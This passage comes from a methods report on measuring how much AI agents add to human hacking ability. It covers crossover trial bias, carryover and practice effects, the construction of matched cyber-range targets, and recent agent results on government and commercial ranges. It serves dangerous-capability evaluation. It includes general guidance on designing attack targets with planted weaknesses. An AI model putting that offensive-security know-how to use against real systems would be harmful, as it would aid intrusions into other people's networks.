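The skipped questions are perhaps more relevant to hacking than the fractions are, because an intrusion can require hours of failed attempts and an operator who gives up early scores zero. But these participants received the same pay regardless of performance, and they lost the AI without warning in the middle of a session. Operators who know days in advance that they will work alone may react differently. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after they lost the AI and don't know whether the effect lasts for hours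 or days.

The loss was concentrated among people who used the AI to get answers. In the largest experiment, they solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. However, participants chose how to use the AI, and those who had access but said they never used it solved 89%, 12 points more than the control group. Since the control group also worked unaided, the non-users were probably already more able or more motivated. Self-selection also affects a comparison in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), where people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute alone, against 3.86 for people who hadn't asked.

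Some evidence points the other way. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. Access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among participants who had asked for explanations. The same review covers a study of 117 people in which ChatGPT improved essays, but its users gained no more or less knowledge than people without it.

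All this evidence concerns people who were learning or doing short exercises. For experienced hackers, the nearest parallel is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues on whether doctors lose skill at colonoscopy after working with AI. The study was observational, and Liu and colleagues class its evidence as correlational. A change in the doctors' results could also have come from a change in their patients or workload. Four hours with an agent seem unlikely to erase years of skill, so in a short trial the main risk for experts is probably reduced effort. Novices may also lose the practice they would have had by working alone.

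### Fatigue, discouragement and motivation

Tiredness affects both sequences. If solo and team attempts are equally tiring, its effect is part of pi. But four hours of typing every command may exhaust people more than four hours of directing an agent, which would lower lambda_H. Signs of fatigue in the logs include longer gaps between commands late in the second attempt and more repeated mistakes.

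Failing the first attempt can also affect the second. At the success rates used earlier, 70% of operators who start alone fail their first attempt, compared with 50% of those who start in a team. Failure will discourage some operators and make others try harder, so its overall effect could be positive or negative. Researchers can check whether operators who failed on X gave up sooner on Y, but those operators may also be less skilled.

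Operators may also react to gaining or losing the agent. An operator who has seen the agent take over X in an hour may see no point in working on Y alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that once people see an AI finish a task in seconds, the same work feels slower and harder without it. This is close to what Greenwald means by sensitization. Greenwald's remedy is to disguise the difference between conditions, for example by changing a room's lighting too gradually for people to notice. That isn't possible here, because operators know whether they have an agent.

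### Asymmetric transfer

Since the two sequences expose operators to different influences, lambda_H and lambda_T are unlikely to be equal. Psychologists call this asymmetric transfer, which means that the effect of doing A first on performance in B differs from the effect of doing B first on performance in A. The figures in the following invented example are percentage points on top of a period effect of +10.

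| What carries over | Effect on a later team attempt | Effect on a later solo attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of targets and weaknesses | 0 | +5 |
| Knowledge of the agent | 0 | 0 |
| Techniques copied from the agent | 0 | +15 |
| Reliance on the agent | 0 | −10 |
| Discouragement after failure | −5 | 0 |
| Total | −5 (lambda_H) | +10 (lambda_T) |

Operators who start alone would succeed 30% of the time in their first attempt and 55% in their second, while those who start in a team would succeed 50% of the time in both. A longer gap between attempts could make the asymmetry worse. If reliance faded completely and the copied techniques didn't, lambda_T would rise from +10 to +20. Greenwald points out more generally that separating treatments in time helps only to the extent that their effects are temporary.

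In 1973, the psychologist Poulton concluded that researchers should ordinarily avoid within-subject designs, or support them with results from separate groups, because exposure to one treatment can change the effect of another. Damos (1986), in *The Use of Interactive Voice Systems to Improve Multiple-Task Performance*, suspected that asymmetric transfer between conditions had biased earlier studies in favour of voice input. Almost all of those studies had found that people doing two tasks at once performed better if they could speak their answers instead of pressing keys. In one experiment that Damos reports, people steered a cursor with one hand while doing mental arithmetic, answering by voice in one condition and by keypad in the other. They steered better when they answered by voice, but this advantage was no longer significant once the researchers discarded everyone's second condition.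 A repeat with separate groups found no advantage for voice in either task.

Discarding half the results also reduces precision, so even a real advantage could have lost significance. Damos's test for asymmetric transfer doesn't separate it from practice either. Damos counted transfer as present if the gap between conditions depended on which came first, but a period effect with no carryover would also meet that test. The repeat with separate groups is better evidence because each participant worked in only one condition, so nothing could carry over from another, although it could have missed a small advantage.

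Greenwald argues that the better design is the one whose context resembles the setting the researcher wants to learn about. Using separate groups doesn't automatically give a more accurate result, because receiving only one treatment is also a context.

Whether a hacking trial should remove carryover depends on who will use the agent. A government may want to know what the agent adds for people who have never worked with one. Only first attempts are relevant to that question, and Greenwald recommends separate groups for measuring effects without practice. For hackers who use agents most days and occasionally lose access, solo performance already includes copied techniques and reliance on the agent, so a solo success rate with that carryover removed wouldn't apply to them. To study people practised in both conditions, Greenwald suggests having them practise before the trial until their performance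 stops improving. Each practice attempt would require four hours and a new target, so this could easily take more time and targets than the trial itself.

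## How carryover changes the estimated synergy

Augmentation compares operators' results with and without the agent's help, while synergy often compares their assisted results with those of the agent alone, which never has a second attempt. Carryover therefore distorts the two estimates by different amounts, and the same crossover results can give a nearly correct estimate of augmentation but a badly wrong estimate of synergy.

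### Bias in augmentation

Each sequence gives its own estimate of the gain from the agent, the team success rate minus the solo rate. With the period effect and carryover terms from the earlier table of expected success rates, the two gains are:

solo then team: mu_T − mu_H + pi + lambda_H

team then solo: mu_T − mu_H − pi − lambda_T

Practice adds to the gain in one sequence and takes the same amount off in the other, so it disappears at the midpoint, which is the crossover's estimate:

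estimated augmentation = mu_T − mu_H + (lambda_H − lambda_T) / 2

*Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials* (Koner, 2024) gives the same result for a trial of two drugs, where the estimate is off by half the difference between their carryovers. Equal carryovers don't bias the estimate, even if they are large, because they cancel as practice effects do.

Practice cancels only if both sequences have equal weight. Shi and Ye show that an average over all operators, regardless of sequence, still contains some of the period effect when one sequence has more operators. If separate coin tosses put 14 operators in the solo-then-team sequence and 10 in the other, this average would retain a sixth of the period effect, pi. Taking the midpoint of the two sequence averages avoids this.

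### Bias in synergy

If the agent does better alone than operators do, estimated synergy is the teams' average success rate minus the agent's. Half of the teams' weight comes from second attempts, so their average is mu_T + (pi + lambda_H)/2. Every agent run is a fresh start, so the agent's average is simply mu_A. Therefore:

estimated synergy = mu_T − mu_A + (pi + lambda_H) / 2

Counterbalancing puts half of the solo attempts and half of the team attempts in the second period. Both averages therefore include half of the practice effect, pi, and subtracting one from the other removes it. The agent's average includes no practice effect, so subtracting it from the teams' average leaves half of pi in the result. A practice effect of 10 points would add 5 points to the estimated synergy even without carryover. Researchers could give the agent a second period by letting it keep its notes from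 X while it attacks Y, but its gain would match the operators' only by coincidence.

lambda_T is missing from the formula because solo attempts play no part in the calculation when the agent is the better single performer. Techniques copied from the agent and reliance on it, which affect later solo attempts, can therefore distort augmentation without touching synergy.

If operators do better alone than the agent does, synergy and augmentation are the same quantity and have the same bias. When the two perform about equally well, practice and carryover can change which seems better. Suppose the agent succeeds 50% of the time and operators alone 47%, but what operators learn in their first attempts raises their average over both periods to 52%. The researchers would then conclude that people outperform the agent, and would calculate synergy by subtracting the operators' 52% instead of the agent's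 50%.

When operators and the agent have similar success rates, chance causes a smaller error in the opposite direction. If both succeed half the time, the higher of the two estimates will usually be above 50%. With 24 solo attempts and a precisely measured agent, it will be about 4 points too high on average, so synergy will look too low by the same amount. Parallel groups have the same problem, and with only 12 solo attempts the error is about 6 points.

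### A worked example

Suppose operators alone succeed 30% of the time, the agent 50% and teams 55%. True augmentation is then 25 points and true synergy is 5. Practice adds 6 points to any second attempt (pi). A team attempt gains another 10 points if the operator worked alone first (lambda_H), and a solo attempt gains another 4 if the operator worked with the agent first (lambda_T).

Operators who start alone succeed 30% of the time, then 71% with the agent, an apparent gain of 41 points. Those who start with the agent succeed 55% of the time with it, then 40% alone, an apparent gain of 15 points. The average of these gains is 28 points, 3 points above the true gain. Teams average 63% over the two periods, so the estimated synergy is 13 points, more than twice its true value.

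An error of 8 points can also reverse a conclusion. If the agent succeeded 60% of the time instead of 50%, true synergy would be −5 points, but the crossover estimate would be +3. A reader would conclude that the agent does better with a person directing it, when it actually does better alone.

Suppose operators come to rely on the agent, so that working with it first lowers their later solo success rate by 6 points instead of raising it by 4. Reliance then exactly offsets practice, and operators who lose the agent succeed 30% of the time. The apparent gain for these operators rises to 25 points and the midpoint rises to 33, but the estimated synergy stays at 13.

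The table adds trials in which everyone works in the same order. lambda_T is 4 points except where stated.

| Plan | Estimated augmentation | Estimated synergy |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 25 | 5 |
| Parallel groups | 25 | 5 |
| Crossover | 28 | 13 |
| Crossover, lambda_T = −6 | 33 | 13 |
| Everyone solo first | 41 | 21 |
| Everyone team first | 15 | 5 |

In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan and colleagues put everyone in the solo condition first. This order leaves all of pi + lambda_H in both the synergy and augmentation estimates. If everyone works in a team first, the synergy estimate is correct because all the team attempts are first attempts, but the augmentation estimate is 10 points too low.

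In a crossover, half of the operators start with the agent, and comparing their team attempts with the agent alone gives the same unbiased estimate as parallel groups. But this discards the team attempts of the other half, leaving no more team attempts than parallel groups would provide.

### When a crossover is still more accurate

A slightly biased estimate can be closer to the truth, on average, than an unbiased one that varies more. Mean squared error measures both problems together:

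mean squared error = variance + bias²

Parallel groups have no bias from carryover, so a crossover is more accurate when its squared bias is smaller than the variance it saves. With s² (the variance of a single attempt's outcome) at 0.25 and r (the correlation between one operator's two attempts) at 0.5, the earlier formulas give estimated augmentation a variance of 1/N in parallel groups and 0.25/N in a crossover with the same number of operators. The bias is half the difference between the carryovers, so the crossover wins if

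|lambda_H − lambda_T| < 2 × √(0.75 / N)

This limit is about 35 points for 24 operators and 12 points for 200. If r is only 0.2, the limits fall slightly, to 32 and 11. With 24 operators, the crossover would keep its advantage in estimating augmentation under almost any plausible carryover.

Synergy is less forgiving. In a parallel trial, N/2 operators make one team attempt each, so the variance of their average is 2s²/N, or 0.5/N. In a crossover all N operators make one, and the variance is s²/N, or 0.25/N. The crossover wins if

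|pi + lambda_H| < 2 × √(0.25 / N)

The carryover limit is about 20 points for 24 operators and 7 points for 200. Uncertainty about the agent's success rate doesn't change these limits because it adds the same amount of variance to both designs. The formula doesn't include r because the team is compared with an agent, not with the same person working alone. A crossover therefore reduces the variance only by doubling the number of team attempts, and ordinary practice, like carryover, reduces this advantage.

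In the worked example, the carryovers differ by 6 points and pi + lambda_H is 16. The next table gives the root mean squared error of each estimate in percentage points, assuming the agent's performance is measured precisely.

| Estimate | Parallel, 24 operators | Crossover, 24 operators | Parallel, 200 operators | Crossover, 200 operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 20 | 11 | 7 | 5 |
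| Synergy | 14 | 13 | 5 | 9 |

For estimating augmentation, the crossover is better than parallel groups with either 24 or 200 operators. For synergy, it is barely better with 24 and much worse with 200, and the two designs perform equally well at about 39. Adding operators reduces the variance but leaves the crossover's 8-point bias unchanged, so parallel groups compare more favorably as the number of operators grows.

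These comparisons give the crossover twice as many attempts as the parallel trial. If attempts are expensive and operators are not, it is fairer to compare a crossover with 24 operators to a parallel trial with 48. *Large-Sample Confidence Intervals for the Treatment Difference in a Two-Period Crossover Trial* (2008) compares the designs with equal numbers of measurements and concludes that researchers should always choose the crossover if they are absolutely certain that carryover does not differ between the treatments.

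Without that certainty, the margin is narrower. A crossover with 24 operators estimates augmentation more accurately than a parallel trial with 48 only if the carryovers differ by less than about 20 points, or 13 if r is 0.2. The crossover is no more accurate for synergy, because both trials produce 24 team attempts and so have equal variances. Any net practice or carryover makes the crossover less accurate. The only reason to prefer a crossover for measuring synergy is a shortage of operators.

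### Bias in a risk judgement

Mean squared error gives errors of the same size equal weight, whatever their cause or direction, but someone deciding whether an agent is too dangerous to release has reasons to weight them differently.

Confidence intervals account for random error but not bias, so a larger trial with the same bias can seem more trustworthy even though its narrower interval is more misleading. In the worked example, the crossover overestimates synergy by 8 points on average. With 200 operators, its 95% interval would extend about 7 points either side of the estimate and contain the true value only about 38% of the time. With 24 operators, the interval would be wide enough to contain the true value 88% of the time.

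Repeating the same crossover wouldn't reveal this bias either. If three laboratories ran it with similar operators and targets, each would overstate synergy by about 8 points, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

The direction of the error matters most. In medicine, the usual worry is declaring a useless treatment effective. Shi and Ye therefore regard carryover that hides part of a benefit as tolerable, because it makes false positives less likely and reduces only statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. They calculate that a crossover with r at 0.5 still has more power than parallel groups of the same size as long as carryover hides less than half of the true effect. The limit is 41% of the effect when r is 0.3 and 61% when r is 0.7.

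For a dangerous capability, understating the effect is worse than overstating it. With the invented carryovers from the previous section (−5 points for lambda_H and +10 for lambda_T) and a true augmentation of 20 points, the crossover estimate would be 12.5 points. A developer that had promised extra safeguards above 15 points would probably not apply them. With 200 operators, a typical 95% interval would run from about 6 to 19 points and exclude the true value.

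Carryover can also make an effect appear when there is none. Koner describes a 1986 argument by Willan and Pater that, in a comparison with a placebo or a standard treatment, a drug with no effect should leave no carryover, so a test for any effect remains valid. That argument is weaker for hacking. An agent could leave success rates unchanged while doing work that operators would otherwise have learned from, and the two carryovers would then differ even though mu_T equals mu_H. If they differed by 6 points, a crossover with 200 operators would give a statistically significant result about 14% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

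If lambda_T appears larger than lambda_H in logs and earlier trials, a crossover probably understates augmentation. A low estimate is then poor evidence of safety, although a high estimate is still good evidence of danger.

### Evidence from published experiments

Researchers can look for such biases by checking whether within-subject experiments report larger effects than between-subject ones. Vaccaro and colleagues made this comparison for human-AI collaboration in general in a 2024 meta-analysis. They reported effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of performance, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

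| Design | Effect sizes | Augmentation (95% interval) | Synergy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-subject (dependent samples) | 198 | 0.74 (0.60 to 0.88) | −0.17 (−0.40 to 0.06) |
| Between-subject (independent samples) | 172 | 0.52 (0.38 to 0.67) | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.09) |

The gap of 0.22 in augmentation is statistically significant (p = 0.029), but the gap of 0.12 in synergy is not. If we treat the two groups of studies as independent, the 95% interval for the synergy gap is roughly −0.19 to 0.43, so it is quite possible that the true gap is as large as the one in augmentation.

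Carryover could explain the gap in augmentation, but it would have to be large. If every within-subject experiment had counterbalanced its conditions, the bias formula implies that lambda_H would have to exceed lambda_T by 0.44 standard deviations on average to produce the gap. That is nearly as large as the whole effect in between-subject experiments. Less carryover would be enough if many experiments had everyone work alone first, because their estimates would include all of pi + lambda_H. The meta-analysis classifies experiments as within-subject or between-subject but doesn't distinguish random from fixed orders.

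Most of these experiments also gave participants little to learn from. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined all 74 papers in the meta-analysis. The typical study had a single session, no practice trials, a median of 30 short tasks and no feedback on whether answers were right. Carryover of 0.44 standard deviations seems unlikely under those conditions. In hacking, by contrast, an operator can see within seconds whether a command worked, so carryover in a hacking trial could be larger than in any of these experiments.

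The two designs may also suit different tasks. Researchers can easily show one person many images with and without AI, whereas a long writing task is harder to repeat. Average augmentation was 0.84 in experiments with images and 0.41 in those with text, a bigger gap than the one between designs. For task type to explain the whole gap between designs, however, the share of image tasks would have to be about 50 percentage points higher in within-subject experiments, with text tasks correspondingly rarer. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed each characteristic separately, so their comparison of designs does not adjust for task type.

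A difference in Hedges' g between designs could also reflect the number of tasks per person. Hedges' g divides the gain by the standard deviation of participants' average scores, which vary less when each person completes more tasks. Suppose AI raises accuracy by 10 percentage points, from about 70%, among people whose true accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points. The same gain gives a g of about 0.8 if each person judges 15 items and about 1.9 if each judges 500. The experiments in the meta-analysis covered roughly that range.

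Missing standard deviations may add to the problem. Where papers didn't report them, Vaccaro and colleagues often calculated them from confidence intervals or standard errors. Some within-subject intervals leave out lasting differences between people, so a standard deviation calculated from one would be too small. If r were 0.5, g would be 41% too large, enough to turn 0.52 into 0.74. However, the same mistake would also make negative synergy more negative, turning −0.29 into −0.41, whereas within-subject experiments reported −0.17. Faulty standardisation is therefore unlikely to be the only cause.

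Selective publication fits the pattern better. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that small experiments reported inflated augmentation, but no such signs for synergy. Within-subject experiments can manage with fewer participants, so selective publication could inflate their augmentation more than that of between-subject experiments, without affecting synergy. Luck may have contributed too. The meta-analysis tested 12 characteristics of the studies for each outcome, and if none of them mattered, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.029 or lower for augmentation would be about 30%, assuming independent tests. (Vaccaro and colleagues had, however, registered experimental design in advance as one of the characteristics to test.)

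Berger and colleagues add an explanation based on learning. Only 10 of the 74 studies had conditions that told participants the right answer after each task. Average synergy was 0.12 with such feedback and −0.17 without it, and the interval for the estimated difference just includes zero (−0.01 to 0.69). When the AI also explained its answers, the averages were further apart, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. If within-subject experiments gave people more feedback or more tasks, their participants may have become better at using the AI.

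None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so studies with feedback may differ from those without it in other ways. But the direction of the association stayed the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted for each characteristic from the original meta-analysis, one at a time. In three studies with data on individual tasks, they found that participants learned to follow the better performer only when they had useful information about who was right. In a hacking trial, this kind of learning causes bias and also makes it unclear what to measure. A team's performance on its first target is a different quantity from its performance after several targets, and the difference may be larger than the synergy itself.

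*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updated the 2024 meta-analysis in October 2026 to cover newer systems. It uses AI agents to find papers, extract results and repeat the analysis as new studies appear, and unlike the 2024 version it is limited to generative AI. Average augmentation was 0.53 across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Average synergy was −0.35 across the 171 effect sizes from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Removing eight outlying experiments out of 54 changed average synergy to −0.20. Both averages have the same sign as in 2024, although the two sets of studies hardly overlap.

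The agents record whether each comparison uses dependent or independent samples, but the article's text doesn't give separate results for the two, so readers can't tell whether the newer data show the earlier gap between designs. Separate results would still be hard to interpret, because *AutoAnalysis* also examines each characteristic separately and warns that the characteristics overlap across studies.

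A crossover can provide a more direct check, because its first attempts form a parallel-groups trial with the same people and tasks. The HIV-prevention trial that Shi and Ye analysed compared a ring with pills in 247 participants. Of those who started with the ring, 55.6% used it consistently, and 44.4% then took the pills consistently. Of those who started with the pills, 48.0% took them consistently, and 52.8% then used the ring consistently. The ring's advantage was 7.6 percentage points in the first period and 8.0 across both periods, so including the second period changed the comparison by 0.4 points.

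The difference would have been larger if the ring had been compared with an outside benchmark, as synergy compares teams with an agent. The ring's average over both periods is 54.2%, 1.4 points below its first-period rate. Both shifts are small, but the standard error of the change in the ring's rate between periods is about 6 points. Even with 247 participants, the trial can't distinguish a negligible combined effect of practice and carryover from one of 10 points.

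## Building matched pairs of targets

An operator who works both solo and in a team needs a different target for each, because a second attempt on the same target would mostly measure memory. Even an operator who failed the first time would know which approaches don't work.

Agents can face the same target repeatedly, but only if researchers reset both the agent and the target between attempts. In RAND's follow-up to its human trial, Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model use progress that a different model had left on a target, which saved time and money. Every attempt, by a person or an agent, should start from a fresh copy of the target.

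### Similarity and transfer

Making the two targets in a pair more alike narrows the gap in difficulty but increases carryover, because operators can reuse more of what they learned on the first target. If the second target is a copy of the first with new passwords, the two are equally hard, but the same exploit path works on both. Operators can reuse little between a web shop and an office network, but nobody knows whether those two are equally hard.

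Researchers can cancel the gap in difficulty by having half the operators work solo on X and half on Y. Counterbalancing cancels the effect of knowing the exploit path only if that knowledge helps later solo and team attempts equally, and even then half of the benefit stays in the synergy estimate. A pair that is slightly too different is therefore safer than one that is slightly too alike, but it makes the estimate less precise. Targets that call on different skills lower r, the correlation between an operator's two results. In the earlier worked case, a fall in r from 0.5 to 0.2 raised the number of operators needed from 25 to 40.

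A reasonable compromise is to match the features that determine how long an attack takes and change the details that an operator could reuse.

| Match | Vary |
|---|---|
| Number of steps to full control | The specific weakness at each step |
| Starting access, such as a network connection but no account | Layout of machines, services and files |
| Tools needed | Names of machines, users and folders |
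| Expected time for each step | Passwords and other credentials |

For example, X and Y might both require four steps: getting an ordinary account through a website, finding a password, using it on a second machine and taking full control of that machine. The website on X could mishandle uploaded files, while the one on Y could fail to check who is logged in. It also helps if different people build the two targets from one specification, since an operator can learn a single builder's habits.

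### How a difficulty gap biases augmentation

Suppose the success rate is 20 percentage points (0.20) higher on X than on Y in both conditions, and the average success rates are the 30% and 50% used earlier.

| Condition | Target X | Target Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Team | 60% | 40% | 50% |

If everyone works solo on X and with the agent on Y, the estimated augmentation is 40 − 40, or zero. If everyone does the reverse, it is 60 − 20, or 40 points. The true value is 20, so tying each target to one condition biases the estimate by the full 20-point difference in difficulty between the targets. Adding operators or randomising the order of conditions doesn't remove this bias.

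Crossing targets with conditions does help. Half the operators work solo on X and in a team on Y, and the other half do the opposite. The apparent gain is zero in the first half and 40 points in the second, so with equal weight on each half the average is 20, however much the targets differ in difficulty. A parallel trial with two targets needs the same balance, and so do the agent-alone runs. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time on X and 50% on Y, true synergy is −10 points, but testing all the teams on Y while splitting the agent's runs evenly would make it look like −20.

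Crossing works less well when target and condition interact, meaning that the agent helps more on one target than on the other. Suppose solo operators still succeed 40% of the time on X and 20% on Y, but teams succeed 80% of the time on X and 20% on Y. The crossed estimate is again 20 points, which is the correct average for this pair, but augmentation is 40 points on X and zero on Y. A trial with two targets like X would have given an estimate of 40. If augmentation varied with a standard deviation of 20 points across all the targets the researchers might have built, using only two targets would add a standard error of 14 points. Only adding targets would reduce this error, and eight targets would bring it down to 7 points.

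### Building and piloting candidates

Expert judgement is a poor guide to how hard a target will be. For *FrontierCyber*, a benchmark of attacks on real software and devices, Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty from features such as the starting privileges, the likely number of steps and the strength of the defences, then labels it Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Sol's success rate barely varied across these three bands, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium.

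These challenges contain no planted weaknesses, so their difficulty is harder to predict than that of a target with an intended route. But a target with an intended route can also contain unintended ones. A security firm helped the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) build Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and the country's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), a misconfigured router still let a model reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. If only one of two matched targets had such a shortcut, they would no longer be matched in difficulty.

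The researchers in the example trial could therefore build six candidates to one specification, run the agent about 20 times on each, and have one or two experienced people attempt them. They would check the logs for shortcuts. After repairing or discarding the faulty candidates, they would pilot the rest on people who resemble the trial's operators but won't take part. They would keep the pair that matches best on both human and agent results, and hold another pair in reserve in case a solution leaks or someone finds a shortcut during the trial. They would need new pilot runs after any late change, because Irregular warns that enabling a single service can create or remove a route.

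A small human pilot can't confirm that two targets are closely matched. With ten people per target and a success rate near 50%, each target's estimated rate has a standard error of 16 points. If the candidates' true rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the gap between two randomly picked candidates has a standard deviation of 21 points. Picking two with identical pilot results lowers that only to about 15 points, or to 10 with 40 people per target. Ten four-hour attempts on each of four candidates would take 160 hours, compared with 192 for the whole 24-operator crossover. The pilot is mainly useful for catching gross mismatches, and crossing has to handle the remaining differences. Recording when each person completes each step gives more information for the same hours.

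Agent pilots also need repeated runs. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested AI systems on realistic networks, reports high variance between runs. Another AISI simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. A single run would most likely have suggested that the target was beyond the model. At a 50% success rate, the standard error is about 11 percentage points with 20 runs and 5 with 100. A hundred runs on a large target are expensive, though. Zorz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

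### Why agent runs can't replace human pilots

Agent runs can't calibrate a target for people, because humans and agents find different things hard. The clearest comparison comes from Tang and colleagues, who gave 12 combinations of agent and model the same 17 challenges that human teams faced in a hacking contest. The table shows the share of each group that solved each of seven of these challenges.

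| Challenge | Human teams | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography 1 | 63% | 33% |
| Forensics 3 | 12% | 33% |
| Web 2 | 5% | 33% |
| Other 2 | 40% | 50% |
| Other 3 | 44% | 92% |
| Forensics 2 | 33% | 41% |
| Cryptography 3 | 26% | 41% |

The top three challenges are equally hard for the agents, but human solve rates on them range from 5% to 63%, so a pilot with only agents could produce poorly matched pairs. A pilot with only humans could also do so, for example by pairing Other 2 with Other 3, which are 5 points apart for humans but 42 for agents. Forensics 2 and Cryptography 3 come closest to matching for both groups.

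These figures are only a rough guide to a trial like the example. The agents' rates come from 12 different systems, not repeated runs of one, and 41 of the 95 players had an AI assistant, so the human rates aren't solo rates. But AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the same mismatch in AISI's own tests, where AI struggles with some tasks that people finish quickly and easily completes others that people find hard. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

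In the contest, the agents did best where they could write and run a program, and worst where they had to keep track of a long interaction. Some obstacles had little to do with security. One challenge was a program with a graphical window, but the agent's workspace had no display, and the agent used up its budget trying to run the program. It found the answer after a person told it to read the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and suggested looking at more of the program.

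The agent's developers gave this kind of help on all five challenges that it had failed alone, and it solved two of them, raising its total from 12 to 14 out of 17. This increase may overstate the positive synergy, because the agent got an extra attempt and human help could only raise the score. Nobody tested whether a person would have got in the way on the other 12. A missing display or a blocked download can determine how much a person adds, so researchers building a matched pair should either remove such obstacles from both targets or, if real attackers would meet them, include the same ones in both.

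### Published solutions

A target with a published solution can be much easier for an agent than its design suggests, because the model may have seen the solution in training. Irregular points out that success on such a target can reflect both reasoning and recall. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) found in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* that web challenges without a published precursor were still hard for agents, but became easier once someone wrote up a solution.

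OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known weaknesses into working attacks. Concerned about contamination, the company then assembled 20 more recent weaknesses in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, reports that Astra's success rate on tests with V8 weaknesses peaked at nearly 40%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's was around 12%. Recall may explain some of the drop from 100%, but the newer weaknesses may also be harder to exploit.

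If a solution to target X has been published, target and condition interact. The agent may reproduce the route into X from its training data, while a solo operator finds it only by searching for the right words. This makes X easier mainly for teams and for the agent alone, and crossing doesn't remove the advantage from their results. Researchers should therefore write both targets from scratch and keep them unpublished, as Tang and colleagues did with all 17 of theirs, rather than reuse an old contest challenge with new passwords.

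New weaknesses and attack techniques also become public during a trial. Irregular does not consider a June run of one model comparable to a September run of another, even on identical challenges. Agent-alone runs should therefore take place in the same weeks as the human sessions, especially if the agent can search the web.

### Floors and ceilings

A target is at the floor if almost nobody succeeds and at the ceiling if almost everybody does. The definition of synergy sets two limits:

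synergy ≤ mu_T

synergy ≤ 100% − mu_A

Teams can't outperform humans or agents working alone on targets so hard that the teams succeed about 0% of the time. If a target is so easy that an agent alone succeeds 95% of the time, synergy can add at most 5 percentage points, however good the operators are.

Nearly everyone in the human trial by Aguirre and colleagues failed RAND's harder attack chains. Months later, the agent in the June 2026 follow-up by Sperisen and colleagues solved every one in under an hour. A person stepped in only to work around processes that had hung.

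Neither version of this experiment could reveal a difference between the crossover and parallel-group designs. With the 2025 chatbots, operators on the harder chains would score about zero in both conditions and both periods, so both designs would estimate augmentation at zero. With the 2026 agent, lone operators would still score about zero, while teams that left the agent to work would score about 100%, so both designs would estimate augmentation at about 100 points and find no synergy. The 16 points of practice and carryover that distorted the earlier worked example could not appear in team scores already near 100%. Researchers who used such targets to check whether a crossover is safe would find that the designs agree and might wrongly conclude that carryover is harmless.

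Observed success rates near 0% or 100% also look more precise than they are. If all 24 operators fail, the observed variance is zero, but a true success rate of 12% would still produce that result about one time in 20.

When most participants fail to complete a target, measuring partial progress can still show some differences between them. Novices in the human trial gained most from AI on the first questions of each chain, a gain that a pass-or-fail score for the whole chain would miss. Irregular records partial progress by planting markers, such as unique files or database entries, that become visible only at a particular stage. Both targets in a matched pair should have markers at corresponding stages.

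When success rates reach the ceiling, researchers could compare speed instead. This is safe only if nearly everyone finishes. Novices who completed a challenge in the human trial did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But if AI also helps slower people to finish, those who finish with AI are no longer comparable to those who finish without it.

### Targets hard enough for current agents

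A reasonable target for measuring synergy is one that the agent, working alone, compromises between 30% and 70% of the time under the trial's limits. Recent results show that a target stays in that range only briefly.

| Target or test | Model working alone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 runs |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 runs |
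| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | No runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |
| FrontierCyber | GPT-6 Astra | 86 of 226 challenges |
| CyScenarioBench | GPT-6 Astra | 59% on average |

The first three results come from AISI and its earlier test of Mythos Preview. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy as the institute's hardest simulation yet, with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no planted route. Scores on Zero Energy went from floor to ceiling between one tested model and the next. The Last Ones suited a synergy trial in April 2026 but is probably far too easy for these newer models.

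CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, looks more promising. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on nine of them. Its average success rate of 59% could combine scenarios it always completes with others it almost never does, so researchers would need the rate for each scenario before pairing any. FrontierCyber is hard enough, and no model tested has solved an Elite challenge, but many of its targets run current, widely used software, so an operator who succeeded could leave the laboratory with a working attack on other people's systems.

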